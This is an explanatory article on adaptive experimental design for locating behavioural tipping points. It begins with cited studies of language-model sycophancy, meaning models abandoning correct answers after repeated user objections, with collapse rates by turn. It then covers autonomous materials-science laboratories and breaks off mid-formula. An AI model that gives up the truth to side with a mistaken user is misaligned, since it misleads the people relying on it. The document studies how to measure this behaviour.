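# Efficiently locating behavioral tipping points in AI models with adaptive experimental design

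## What a behavioral tipping point is and how adaptive experiments find one

A behavioral tipping point is a setting at which an AI model changes from mostly one kind of behavior to mostly another. The setting can be a prompt, an incentive, the training data or the size of the model. For example, a language model may refuse a question that it would answer if worded differently, or it may keep to a correct answer after two objections from a user but drop it after ten. Developers look for these points because good behavior at the settings they tested gives little assurance about nearby ones.

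The search takes a lot of computation because every test means running the model, usually many times, and some tests mean training a new model first. Adaptive design reduces that computation by choosing each experiment based on the results so far. The methods are older than today's language models. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, developed theirs to find which values of seven cosmological parameters fit measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe. Materials scientists use similar methods in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and instruments run it.

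### Rates, thresholds and boundaries

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how it grows as an argument continues. They had one language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns. A judge, meaning a language model or classifier that labels each answer, recorded a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false claim as its own view. Each of the 100 questions rested on a false assumption, for example that stoplights detect cars by weight. The table gives the percentage of questions on which four commercial models had collapsed by a given turn.

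| Model | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | 20 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

(Between 2 and 8 of each model's collapses are questions on which it never stated the correct answer in the first place.)

A setting is one combination of the things an experimenter can vary; here only the length of the argument varies. The behavior rate is the probability that a model shows a given behavior at a given setting, and each number in the table estimates one such rate. A tipping point is a setting at which the behavior rate crosses a chosen threshold, so its location depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-5.6 Terra tips between turns 10 and 15, Claude Sonnet 5 between turns 5 and 10, and Gemini and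 DeepSeek both by turn 5. With a threshold of 90%, Gemini tips between turns 5 and 10, DeepSeek tips at about turn 20, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 do not tip within 25 turns.

The experimenter chooses the threshold to suit the purpose, since nothing inside the model makes 50% special. A 50% threshold suits the question of which of two behaviors dominates, while a developer who fears a rare but harmful answer might pick 1%. Other fields also choose thresholds to suit the purpose. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos et al., 2013) mapped where algae in a lake exceed a danger level, and left the choice of that level to lake experts. It also covered cases where nobody can name a level in advance, by setting the threshold at a fixed share of the highest value, which is itself unknown.

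The rates in the table cannot fall as turns are added, because a collapse by turn 5 still counts at turn 10. When pressure is increased in other ways, the rate can fall. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had a user contradict a model's moral verdict in a single sentence, at three levels of stated confidence, and compared each result with a replay of the same conversation without that sentence. For GPT-5 mini, a hesitant user raised the share of changed verdicts by 25.2 percentage points, a fairly confident user by 39.8 and a certain user by 21.0. With a threshold of 30 points, this model has two tipping points, one on each side of the fairly confident user, and an experimenter who tested only the hesitant and certain users would miss both. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was smallest with the certain user and largest with the hesitant one.

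Even the order of objections from weak to strong is disputable. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that a bare statement of the wrong answer swayed models more often (57.9% on average) than an appeal to authority did (45.1%). *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found the expected order, with models changing their answers in 4–11% of cases after "Are you sure?" and in 15–34% after an explicit false claim. An experiment therefore has to define "a stronger objection" before using strength as an axis, and the number of turns is a safer choice.

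It also helps to know how often a model abandons its answer with no pressure at all. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote verdicts into conversations as if the model had given them, then followed them with a neutral remark. OLMo-3 7B, at the end of its first round of training, had a 46% average probability of abandoning the verdict. A 50% threshold for that model would be only four percentage points above its rate without pressure.

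When the experimenter varies two things at once, such as the number of objections and the difficulty of the question, the tipping points form a curve, and with three they form a surface. The full set of tipping points is the boundary, and each region on either side, where one behavior dominates, is a regime. A regime corresponds to what physicists call a phase of a material, and the behavior rate corresponds to an order parameter, the measured quantity that distinguishes one phase from another.

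### Steep curves and true jumps

A tipping point can be part of a gradual or an abrupt change in behavior. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Huang and Cai therefore measured pressure on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where the effect of a given remark is added to the item's starting value. The same push changes the probability less near 0 and 1 than in the middle. For example, a push of 2 log-odds units raises a rate of 0.02 to 0.13, 0.50 to 0.88, and 0.98 only to 0.997. A model that starts at 0.02 can thus seem unaffected by pressure and then give way quickly, even though each unit of pressure has the same effect on the log-odds.

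If each step along an axis adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds, the rate p follows an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−b(x−x₀))), where x is the position on the axis and x₀ is the position where p = 0.5. The rate climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over about 4.4/b steps. With b = 0.2, that takes 22 steps and looks gradual. With b = 10, it takes less than half a step, so tests at whole steps would show a sudden jump from a low rate to a high one even though the underlying curve is smooth.

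A true jump has no intermediate rates, however finely the experimenter divides the axis. To check for one, the experimenter can test more settings around the crossing and see whether rates such as 0.3 or 0.6 appear. Some axes can't be divided finely enough for this check. The number of turns in a conversation, for example, takes only whole values, so the experimenter can report at most the size of the largest change in rate between adjacent settings.

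Averaging over questions can make sharp switches look gradual. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, each argument ends at the turn when the model collapses, but the percentages over 100 questions rise smoothly because different questions collapse at different turns. Huang and Zhang found a similar variation between questions. A fairly confident objection had an effect about 40 points larger on items where the model's repeated answers had been split than on items where they had all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on ten such split items, against 25.5 over the whole set. Anyone who reports a tipping point therefore has to specify the questions as well as the threshold.

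### What a grid costs

The simplest way to find a tipping point is to test every setting on an evenly spaced grid. On one axis with 100 steps and 40 conversations per step, that takes 4,000 conversations. If the rate only rises along the axis and every test reveals it exactly, the experimenter can instead test the middle step, keep the half that must contain the crossing, and repeat. Seven tests, or 280 conversations, are enough because seven halvings can separate 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. An axis ten times as long needs only three or four more tests.

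A two-axis grid wastes most of its tests. Suppose it has n rows and n columns, with one test per cell, and the boundary is monotone, only descending from left to right. The boundary has this shape if harder questions need fewer objections to tip. It starts in one cell and enters a new one each time it crosses a grid line. It can cross each of the n−1 inner vertical lines once and each of the n−1 inner horizontal lines once, so it visits at most 1 + 2(n−1) = 2n−1 cells. For n = 20, that is 39 of 400, so more than nine in ten tests fall inside a regime, where the behavior doesn't change. For n = 100, it is at most 199 of 10,000. Adding a third axis increases the number of cells the boundary can pass through. By a similar count, a monotone surface can pass through 1,141 of the 8,000 cells in a 20-by-20-by-20 grid.

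An experimenter can't test only the 39 cells, because the search must first find the curve. Running the halving procedure along each of the 20 rows would take about five tests a row, or 100 in all. That is fewer than the grid needs, but it makes no use of the similar tipping points in neighboring rows, and it fails if a row crosses the threshold twice. A deeper obstacle, which Bryan and colleagues point out, is that halving depends on searching along a line, where one setting below the threshold and one above it enclose a crossing point. In two or more dimensions, two such settings have a whole curve or surface of crossing points between them, so closing in on one point leaves the rest unknown. The region above the threshold may also consist of several separate parts.

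### Noisy answers

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an experimenter has to estimate the true behavior rate p from the share of N answers that show the behavior. The typical gap between that share and p is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/N), which is 0.079 for p = 0.5 and N = 40. If the experiment were repeated many times, the observed share would fall between 0.42 and 0.58 about two-thirds of the time, and between 0.35 and 0.65 about 95% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, so reducing it to 0.02 takes 625. For a given N, the error is largest at p = 0.5, near where a search for the 50% point takes most of its samples. At p = 0.95, 40 answers give an error of only 0.034.

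Simple halving cannot correct for this. Suppose the tipping point is at step 70 of 100, and the experimenter holds only one conversation per step to save money. At step 50, the model gives up its answer one time in five. If it does so in this test, halving treats step 50 as past the tipping point and discards everything above it. The remaining six tests all fall below step 50, where the model nearly always keeps its answer, so each one pushes the estimate back up toward 50. The search ends twenty steps below the true tipping point, and nothing in the later results reveals the error.

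Running 40 conversations at step 50 would make that mistake very unlikely. Mistakes can still happen near the tipping point. If a step's true surrender rate is 0.45, there is about a one in five chance that more than half of 40 conversations will end in surrender. These errors matter little, since such a step is nearly a tipping point anyway. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, allow for them by accepting any place where the rising probability comes within a margin ε of the target. They compare the task to finding the dose of a substance that kills half a population. The number of conversations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires four times as many conversations.

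A simple fix is to repeat each test until the search is unlikely to move in the wrong direction. Gretta and Price's method instead never rules out any part of the axis. It assigns each part a probability of containing the crossing, tests the step that splits the total probability in half, and then adjusts the probabilities according to the answer. For a target of one half and a margin of 0.1, one answer multiplies the probabilities on one side by 1.2 and those on the other by 0.8. A 50–50 split becomes 60–40, and later answers can reverse it. In simulations with this margin, their full method beat plain repetition on axes of a thousand steps or more, and with a billion steps it used 2.3 times fewer answers. On an axis of 100 steps, repetition is a reasonable choice.

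Running more conversations doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. Tang and colleagues had a person relabel 50 turns from the false-assumption questions, and the person agreed with the judge on 86% of them. If a judge mislabels 14% of the answers that show a behavior and 14% of those that don't, a true rate of 0.5 is still measured as 0.5, but a true rate of 0.9 is measured as 0.79. This error would therefore make a tipping point at the 90% threshold shift or disappear, without affecting one at 50%.

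### The adaptive loop

Most adaptive searches over more than one axis follow the same cycle. *Efficient Phase Diagram Sampling by Active Learning* (Dai, Bruss and Glotzer, 2018) describes it for a boundary between two regimes.

1. The experimenter tests a few settings at random. Quasi-random sampling, a fixed and evenly spread choice that ignores results, also works, and it doubles as the baseline for judging whether the adaptive part helped.
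2. A surrogate model, a cheap statistical model, predicts the result at every untested setting and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
3. An acquisition rule, a formula, turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score.
4. The experimenter runs the real test at the setting with the highest score, adds the result to the data and fits the surrogate again.
5. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it.

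The initial samples matter, even though they are few, because the surrogate has no evidence of a boundary until tests have landed in both regimes. Dai and colleagues began with five samples and required that both regimes appear among them. If one regime covers only 5% of the settings, five random tests miss it 77% of the time, and twenty still miss it 36% of the time.

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out, but Gotovos and colleagues use a more informative one. At each setting, they compute a range that very probably contains the true value. Once the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, up to a small tolerance, they permanently classify the setting as above or below it. The search stops when every setting is classified. They proved that, with high probability, every misclassified setting has a true value within the tolerance of the threshold. The proof assumes that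 the surrogate describes the function correctly.

The experimenter must also decide how many conversations to hold at one setting before moving on. In *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation*, Shekhar and Javidi (2019) divide the space into cells and keep testing a cell's center as long as the sampling noise exceeds the amount by which the true value could vary inside the cell. They then split the cell, because more repetition would add little. If the rate could vary by 0.2 within a cell, 40 conversations are enough, since 1.96 standard errors come to 0.155. If it could vary by only 0.1, about 96 are needed. The cells end up smaller along the boundary than far from it.

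Waiting for each result before choosing the next test is slow when a laboratory or a language model can handle many tests at once. Dai and colleagues also chose settings in batches of five. They picked the best-scoring setting, lowered the scores around it as if they had already tested there, and then picked the next. On a simulated fluid, both the one-at-a-time and batch versions located the boundary far more accurately than a grid with the same number of tests. Dai and colleagues estimated that their approach needed 80% fewer tests to reach a given precision.

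### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby settings give similar results. For every setting, it gives a best guess, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how far off the guess might be. A test moves the guess toward the observed result and reduces the uncertainty, most strongly at the tested setting and less with distance. A formula called the kernel determines how fast this influence fades. Dai and colleagues use the most common kernel, in which the correlation between two settings at distance d is e^(−d²/2l²). The length l is roughly the distance over which results stay similar, and the software usually estimates it from the data.

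Suppose the guess before any test is 0.5, give or take 0.3, at every step of the 100-step axis, and l is 10 steps. A large test at step 80 gives a rate of 0.9, which we treat as exact for simplicity.

| Step | Correlation with step 80 | Best guess μ | Uncertainty σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 70 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The new guess is the starting guess plus the correlation times the difference between the test result and the starting guess, so at step 70 it is 0.5 + 0.61 × 0.4 ≈ 0.74. The test gives almost no information about step 50. With several tests, the calculation weighs them jointly and discounts each for its noise, but far from the data the surrogate still returns to its starting guess and full uncertainty.

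An ordinary Gaussian process does not assume that the rate rises with pressure, and it can predict rates above 1. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) fixes the second problem by modeling a hidden score that can take any value and converting it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. This version can also be fitted directly to single yes-or-no answers, which suits both the perception experiments it was designed for and tests of whether an AI model gives up its answer or keeps it. A sharp jump in the rate still conflicts with the assumption that nearby pressure levels produce similar rates.

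### Choosing the next test

Level-set estimation is the name for an adaptive search for the boundary where a quantity crosses a threshold. Its acquisition rule has to weigh closeness to the threshold against ignorance. Bryan and colleagues tried each alone. A rule that always tested the setting with the most doubtful classification found a piece of the boundary and kept returning to it. A rule that always tested the most uncertain setting spread its tests over the whole space. Their straddle rule adds the two considerations:

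score = −|μ − γ| + 1.96σ

Here γ is the threshold. The first term penalizes distance from it, and the second rewards uncertainty. The factor 1.96 comes from the range μ ± 1.96σ, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the surrogate is right. Take γ = 0.5 and three candidate settings:

| Candidate | μ | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.098 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.192 |
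| C | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.254 |

The rule picks B. Setting A's best guess is exactly on the threshold, but earlier tests have already measured its rate precisely, so one more would move the estimated boundary very little. B's best guess is farther from the threshold but much less certain. Its true rate could easily be 0.4, which would put it on the other side of the threshold. C is almost certainly a setting where the model gives up. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent definition of the score as how far the 95% range extends past the threshold on its shorter side. For B, the range begins at 0.308, which is 0.192 below the threshold. For C, it begins at 0.754, above the threshold, so the score is negative.

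The choice of factor can also change whether A or B is tested next. With 1 in place of 1.96, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0, so the search would stay on the part of the boundary that is already known. With 10, uncertainty outweighs everything else in the score. Inatsu and colleagues show both effects on a test curve, where a factor of 1 kept the tests close to the threshold and a factor of 10 spaced them almost evenly. They instead draw a new factor at random in each round, averaging about 1.25, so that the search alternates between refining and exploring.

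How many tests the straddle rule saves depends on the problem. Bryan and colleagues counted the tests needed to place 99% of points on the correct side of a winding two-dimensional boundary. The straddle rule needed 106 on average, compared with 207 for choosing the most uncertain setting and 617 for choosing at random. In four dimensions, with a target of 95%, the straddle rule needed 1,265 and random choice 6,254. These were smooth mathematical functions, which are easier for a Gaussian process to model than noisy answers or abrupt jumps.

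### Why a search for the maximum looks in the wrong place

Many readers will know adaptive design as Bayesian optimization, which uses the same loop and often the same surrogate to find the setting with the highest or lowest value. *Exploring Bayesian Optimization* (Agnihotri and Batra, 2020) explains it with a prospector who wants to find the richest spot on a line of ground but can afford to drill only a few times. Mapping the poor ground carefully would waste money, so the prospector drills where the expected yield is high or where it is uncertain enough that it could be high. One common rule scores each setting by μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the surrogate's predicted mean and standard deviation, and a larger λ gives more weight to exploring uncertain settings.

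Under that rule, again with a factor of 1.96, candidate A scores 0.598, B scores 1.092 and C scores 1.146. The next test therefore goes to C, which the straddle rule ranks last. On a rising curve, a search for the highest rate of surrender ends up at the fiercest objections and a search for the lowest rate ends up at the mildest, while the tipping point lies somewhere between them.

An experimenter could instead set the optimizer to minimize the distance between the rate and the threshold. This works on a single axis with one crossing. With two axes, every point on the boundary minimizes that distance equally well, so the optimizer can stop after finding one cell of a possible 39.

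*Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) uses one algorithm for both optimization and level-set estimation, changing only the set of settings whose uncertainty it tries to shrink. For optimization, the set contains every setting that might still be the maximum. For level-set estimation, it contains every setting not yet classified. With the 95% ranges above, an optimizer would keep B and C and drop A, whose rate cannot plausibly match C's. A boundary search would keep A and B and drop C, which is already classified.

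## Self-driving laboratories: mapping the phases of materials

Materials scientists often want to know where a material changes phase and which composition has the best properties. The two questions are related because properties such as magnetism depend on crystal structure, and the best value often lies inside a particular phase or on the boundary between two. *On-the-fly Closed-loop Autonomous Materials Discovery via Bayesian Active Learning* (Kusne, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes CAMEO, a system that used this relation to speed up its search. CAMEO controlled X-ray measurements at an accelerator laboratory in California. It first mapped the phases and then used the map to look for the best material.

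### How CAMEO maps phases

The team wanted a better material for optical memory. Some alloys of germanium, antimony and tellurium can switch between a disordered and a crystalline state, and a device can store information in the optical difference between the two. They coated a silicon wafer with a thin film whose mix of the three elements varied across the wafer, and divided the film into 177 samples. The three proportions add up to 100%, so any two determine the third, and the search had two axes.

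X-ray diffraction reveals how the atoms in a sample are arranged. X-rays reflect off the regularly spaced layers of atoms in a crystal, and at certain angles the reflections reinforce each other. For X-rays of wavelength λ and layers a distance d apart, the first such angle θ satisfies λ = 2d sin θ. A plot of intensity against angle therefore has peaks whose positions identify the crystal structure, and a sample that contains two phases shows both sets of peaks. The peaks also shift slightly when the composition changes within a phase, so software that only compares patterns may classify one phase as several.

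CAMEO groups the samples using a graph in which each sample is a point joined by lines to the samples closest to it in composition. The software favors maps in which connected samples belong to the same phase region. It also applies physical rules. For example, no phase can be present in a negative amount, and the Gibbs phase rule of thermodynamics limits how many phases can coexist in one place. If a region comes out in two unconnected pieces, the software counts each piece as a separate region.

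The lines can also encode what is already known about the samples. The team had scanned the whole wafer with light beforehand, and they gave a line more weight if the two samples it connects had similar optical spectra.

CAMEO then extends the map to samples it has not measured. For each unmeasured sample, the probability of belonging to a region is the weighted average of its neighbors' probabilities. Suppose seven samples lie in a row, neighbors are weighted equally, and measurements have put the first sample in phase A and the last in phase B. The five samples between them have probabilities of 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of being in phase A. If the software assigns each one to its more likely phase, the expected number of errors is 1/6 + 2/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 1.5.

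CAMEO next measures the sample that would reduce this expected number most, a rule called risk minimization. Measuring the middle sample would leave two doubtful samples on one side of it, with 1/3 of an expected error each, or 0.67 in total. Measuring the sample next to the known A would probably give another A and leave 1.2 expected errors. It has a one in six chance of giving a B and leaving none, so the average is 1.0. CAMEO therefore picks the middle, as simple halving would. Unlike halving, the rule also works on a two-dimensional wafer, where it favors uncertain stretches of the boundaries.

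### What the tenfold saving counts

CAMEO mapped phases until its map scored at least 80% for similarity with the map from four measurements earlier. It then turned to the optical property, fitting a separate Gaussian process inside each phase region and searching the region with the highest expected value. A single Gaussian process would smooth over any jump in the property at a phase boundary, which the separate fits avoid.

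On its 19th iteration, the system found a material whose optical bandgap, the energy at which it starts to absorb light, differs by 0.76 electronvolts between the two states. The difference for a standard memory alloy is 0.23. The new material lay on the boundary between a region with one phase and a region with two, which supports mapping phases first.

The 19 iterations took about 10 hours, and measuring all 177 samples took over 90. The reported tenfold saving compares these two efforts, so it applies to finding the best material. A complete and accurate phase map could need more measurements. Measuring every sample is also an easy baseline to beat. In a harder comparison, Kusne and colleagues replayed the search 100 times on the recorded data, alongside ordinary Bayesian optimization that ignored phases. They put CAMEO's largest average lead at about 20 iterations in the main text and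 30 in the methods. The loop also included a person, who spent up to 20 minutes per sample working out the bandgap from the optical data.

### Physical knowledge or a better sampling rule?

CAMEO combines physical rules with an adaptive choice of samples, so its overall result doesn't show which of them helped. In *Physics in the Machine*, Kusne, McDannald and colleagues (2021) varied the two separately. They used a wafer of 278 iron–gallium–palladium samples that experts had already sorted into phases, and scored the map each method produced from about 10% of them.

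The score compares the map with the experts' grouping, using pairs of samples. It is the square root of the product of two shares: the share of pairs grouped together on the map that the experts also grouped together, and the share of the experts' pairs that are also together on the map. A perfect map gets 100%.

| How the method chose samples | Standard clustering | CAMEO's mapping | CAMEO's mapping with theoretical phase diagram |
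|---|---|---|---|
| In order across the wafer | 45 | 64 | – |
| At random | 71 | 72 | – |
| Evenly spread | 74 | 74 | – |
| Risk minimization | – | 80 | 85 |

(Risk minimization needs CAMEO's graph, so it can't run with standard clustering.)

Spreading the samples out produced the largest gain, raising the score from 45 to 74 with standard clustering and no adaptive choice or added physics. CAMEO's physical rules added 19 points when the samples were badly placed, but nothing when they were evenly spread. Adaptive choice added 6 points over even spreading, and the theoretical diagram added 5 more. So when an adaptive method beats samples taken in order, most of its advantage may come from coverage, which a fixed quasi-random design also provides. The 6 points may slightly overstate the benefit of adaptive choice, since the team had tuned CAMEO's settings on this same wafer.

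The theoretical diagram corrected mistakes in the map when there were few measurements. As measurements accumulated, it introduced errors, and the version without it ended up more accurate. The diagram had been calculated for bulk material, while the wafer carried a thin film, whose phases can differ.

### AMASE: a theory that updates during the experiment

One remedy is to use the measurements to correct the theory. In *Real-time experiment-theory closed-loop interaction for autonomous materials science*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with AMASE, a system that charted how a thin film of tin and bismuth changes with composition and temperature. Tin crystals can hold a limited amount of dissolved bismuth, and the limit depends on temperature. Beyond it, separate bismuth crystals form. AMASE's main task was to trace this limit. It then followed a second boundary, above which the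 film is entirely liquid.

The search at each temperature is a one-dimensional problem:

1. The system measures the diffraction pattern at one composition, and a neural network checks for a peak that belongs to bismuth crystals.
2. A Gaussian process classifier, a surrogate model for yes-or-no results, estimates the probability of bismuth crystals at every composition.
3. The system measures next where this probability changes most sharply.
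4. The search ends after measurements one percentage point to either side confirm the boundary.

This takes about six measurements and 40 minutes. The thermodynamic calculation then extends the result to other temperatures. At any temperature and composition, a material in equilibrium has the combination of phases with the lowest Gibbs free energy, which equals enthalpy (roughly, heat content) minus temperature times entropy. AMASE starts with a formula for the free energy of each phase (solid tin, solid bismuth and the liquid). Software fits each formula's two main adjustable parameters to the boundaries measured so far and then calculates the whole phase diagram, usually in less than a minute.

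The fit runs ten times, and the variation between the ten diagrams shows where the calculated boundary is uncertain. AMASE then measures at the temperature where the boundary is most uncertain, up to 30 °C above the last one. It only raises the temperature, because heating changes the film irreversibly. At the new temperature, the classifier uses the calculated boundary as its initial estimate. If the calculation is wrong, the new measurements move the boundary and the next fit changes the free energies.

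The complete run took 8 hours and 22 minutes and used 66 measurements at 11 temperatures. A grid over the same range in 10 °C steps would have needed 400 measurements and more than 60 hours, hence the reported sixfold reduction. The shorter run also protected the film, which 60 hours of heating in air would have damaged through evaporation and oxidation.

Much of the sixfold reduction in measurements would have been possible without thermodynamics. The grid's 400 points cover 25 compositions at each of 16 temperatures. Repeatedly halving the range of compositions can find one boundary among 25 in five measurements, or 80 for all 16 temperatures. AMASE made 66 measurements, which is six at each of 11 temperatures, including the confirming ones. The thermodynamic calculation reduced the number of measurements mainly by letting AMASE skip the other five temperatures.

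To isolate this effect, Liang and colleagues simulated 20 runs each of AMASE and a version without thermodynamics, which used only a Gaussian process to track the boundaries. That version could not skip temperatures, and it needed clearly more measurements than AMASE. The number of measurements also varied more from run to run.

The calculation could also predict parts of the diagram that the wafer didn't cover. The film contained between 71% and 95% tin, but AMASE predicted that the mixture with the lowest melting point would have 53.3% tin and melt at 133.1 °C. The team tested this with a second film and measured 55.5 ± 1.5% tin and 133.2 ± 10 °C. The known values for bulk material are 59.5% and 140.7 °C. A surrogate that only assumes similar results at nearby settings could not have made this prediction, because its predictions far from the data return to their starting values.

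### Choosing several tests at once

CAMEO and AMASE measured one sample at a time. Simulations can run side by side, and Dai and colleagues designed their search to take advantage of that. They label the two phases −1 and 1, so the estimated boundary lies where the Gaussian process predicts μ = 0. Leaving out measurement noise, their acquisition rule is

score = σ / (|μ| + ε)

where ε is a small number, 0.01 in their simulated-fluid test. Without ε, every setting on the estimated boundary would have an infinite score, however well the earlier tests had covered it. With ε = 0.01, a setting on the boundary scores 10 if its uncertainty σ is 0.1 and 30 if it is 0.3. A setting with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3 scores only 1.4. The rule thus keeps much closer to the estimated boundary than the straddle rule, which would prefer this third setting to the first.

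The highest-scoring settings usually lie close together, so the batch version lowers the scores in a circle around each setting it picks. The circle's radius depends on how far the result could move the boundary. A test on the estimated boundary, where the prediction is 0, will return −1 or 1, so the prediction there will change by 1. If predictions change by at most L per unit of distance, the new boundary must be at least 1/L away. On axes that run from 0 to 1, L = 5 gives a radius of 0.2.

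A similar argument sets the radius for a setting chosen for its uncertainty, based on how quickly σ can change with distance. In their example applications, Dai and colleagues replaced the two radii with their geometric mean, which made the method slightly more robust.

In the simulated-fluid test, running 190 simulations in batches of five took 38 rounds and located the boundary about as accurately as running them one at a time. If each simulation took an hour, the batches would take 38 hours instead of 190. The number of simulations stays the same, so batching saves time but not computation.

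Some instruments test a batch of conditions in a single run. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning*, Chang, Amsler and colleagues (2026) heated stripes of oxide film with a laser that was hottest in the middle, so each pass tested a continuous range of temperatures. Their system can choose each stripe based on what its whole temperature range would reveal, rather than on its peak temperature alone. A scientist watches the results and can change which phases the system is trying to make.

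### Colloids and alloys in 2026

The methods so far all sort results into phases before looking for the boundary. Vadhavkar, Bajracharya and colleagues (2026) skipped this step in *Gradient-based active learning for intelligent discovery of colloidal phase diagrams*. They simulated 62,500 particles in a liquid. The particles stay dispersed if they attract each other weakly and clump together if they attract each other strongly. The order parameter, the average number of neighbors around a particle, was 2.9 in one dispersed example and 7.3 in one clumped example.

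Vadhavkar and colleagues search for the place where the number of neighbors changes fastest, since physics predicts a sharp change at a phase transition. Other researchers often place the boundary at six neighbors. The slope of a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process, so the surrogate supplies an estimated slope and its uncertainty. The acquisition rule adds the two. To spread the tests out, the method excludes an ellipse around each earlier test. If the change is steep from left to right, the ellipse is tall and narrow, which pushes the next test up or down along the boundary.

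With this rule, a few dozen simulations were enough to locate the boundary when one or two quantities varied. The rule did better than random choice and a standard rule from Bayesian optimization. The second comparison is not very demanding, because the standard rule is designed to find the highest number of neighbors, which lies deep in the clumped phase. Comparison with a boundary-seeking rule such as the straddle would have been a harder test. The researchers also set the size of the ellipses separately for each pair of axes, using their knowledge of the material.

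Searching for the steepest change in a language model's behavior would avoid choosing a threshold, but it could miss the change a developer cares about. If a model's rate of harmful answers rises slowly from 0 to 5% and then jumps to 90%, the steepest point may lie far beyond the setting where the rate crosses 1%, which might be the developer's threshold.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian active learning to accelerate high throughput phase diagram exploration*, looked for mixtures of nickel, titanium, hafnium and copper in which one crystal structure makes up more than 80% of the material. Only this structure allows the alloy to return to its original shape after deformation. The suitable mixtures form several small, separate regions, which makes the search harder. Each test was a thermodynamic calculation in place of a laboratory experiment.

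Fan and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with label propagation, which spreads labels between neighbors much as CAMEO's mapping does. After nine random samples and 80 further tests, the estimated error was 9.7% for label propagation and 5.6% for a Gaussian process with an adjustable version of the straddle rule. The Gaussian process's error fell to 4.1% when each test returned the exact share of the structure instead of a yes or no. Label propagation used many tests in regions that were already clear, and missed small pockets. The comparison did not include CAMEO's risk minimization, but it did include a successful rule based on the same idea, which picks the test expected to most reduce errors over the whole map. That rule reached an error of 4.8%.

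These error figures average the surrogate's own estimate of the probability that it is wrong at each composition, so an overconfident surrogate could get a low figure for a poor map. The maps give some independent support for the figures, since the Gaussian process methods found several of the known pockets.

### Phasonaut: language models that define the phases

AMASE tracked a diffraction peak chosen in advance, and Vadhavkar and colleagues knew that counting neighbors would distinguish the phases. In a new system, a researcher may not know what to measure. In *Fully Automated Discovery of Phase Diagrams Using Agentic Large Language Models*, Amelung, Nägele and Marquardt (2026) had language models decide what to measure. Their system, Phasonaut, studies simulated magnets made of many small interacting spins, which behave like compass needles. Two quantities vary, but the language models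 are not told what the quantities are or which equations govern the spins.

Phasonaut has two agents, which are language models that can run code and experiments in a loop. The first plots results from a coarse grid and writes code for candidate order parameters, such as the average direction of the spins or the strength of repeating patterns. It then returns a list of phases and a function that assigns any result to one of them. The second agent chooses where to run new experiments, labels them with this function and draws the boundaries between phases.

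Amelung and colleagues tested the system on eight magnets with known phase diagrams, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 five times on each. For each true phase, they divided the area shared by the true and predicted regions by the total area the two cover, then averaged over the phases. Missing a phase lowers the score sharply. If four phases have equal areas and the agent merges two of them, the four values are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average is 0.63.

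The agents often drew accurate diagrams, and most of their mistakes were about what counts as a phase. One magnet has two kinds of spiral pattern, and none of the five runs separated them. In another magnet, every run reported a phase that doesn't exist. A third magnet has an unusual phase with no simple alignment of spins, which the agents recognized in only two of five runs. The newer GPT-5.4 separated the two spirals in three of five runs. When three copies of the first agent analyzed the same data and passed all their findings to the second, all five runs separated the spirals, with no extra experiments.

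To isolate the effect of choosing experiments, the researchers gave every run the same good order parameters. Some agents chose their own experiments, while others received results from a fixed grid. The budgets were 49, 81 and 144 experiments, with seven runs of GPT-5.4 for each combination of method and budget. The agents that chose their own experiments ran lines of tests across suspected boundaries and added single tests at uncertain points. They were more accurate on average than those given the grid, sometimes without using their whole budget. But accuracy varied considerably between runs in every group, so a single run is weak evidence of which approach is better. With GPT-5.2, the researchers found no significant advantage to choosing experiments over using the grid.

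This comparison used one magnet and didn't include a Gaussian process with an acquisition rule, so it doesn't show whether a language model chooses experiments better than a formula that takes almost no computation. A typical Phasonaut run costs three to four dollars in language-model use.

The agents also needed help to draw the boundaries. When they wrote their own fitting code, the curves were often ragged or failed to meet. The researchers therefore supplied a curve-fitting tool. The agent states which boundaries meet where, proposes a type of curve for each and supplies the labeled experiments. The tool then adjusts the curves to put each experiment on the correct side, using the penalty

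ε ln(1 + e^(−d/ε))

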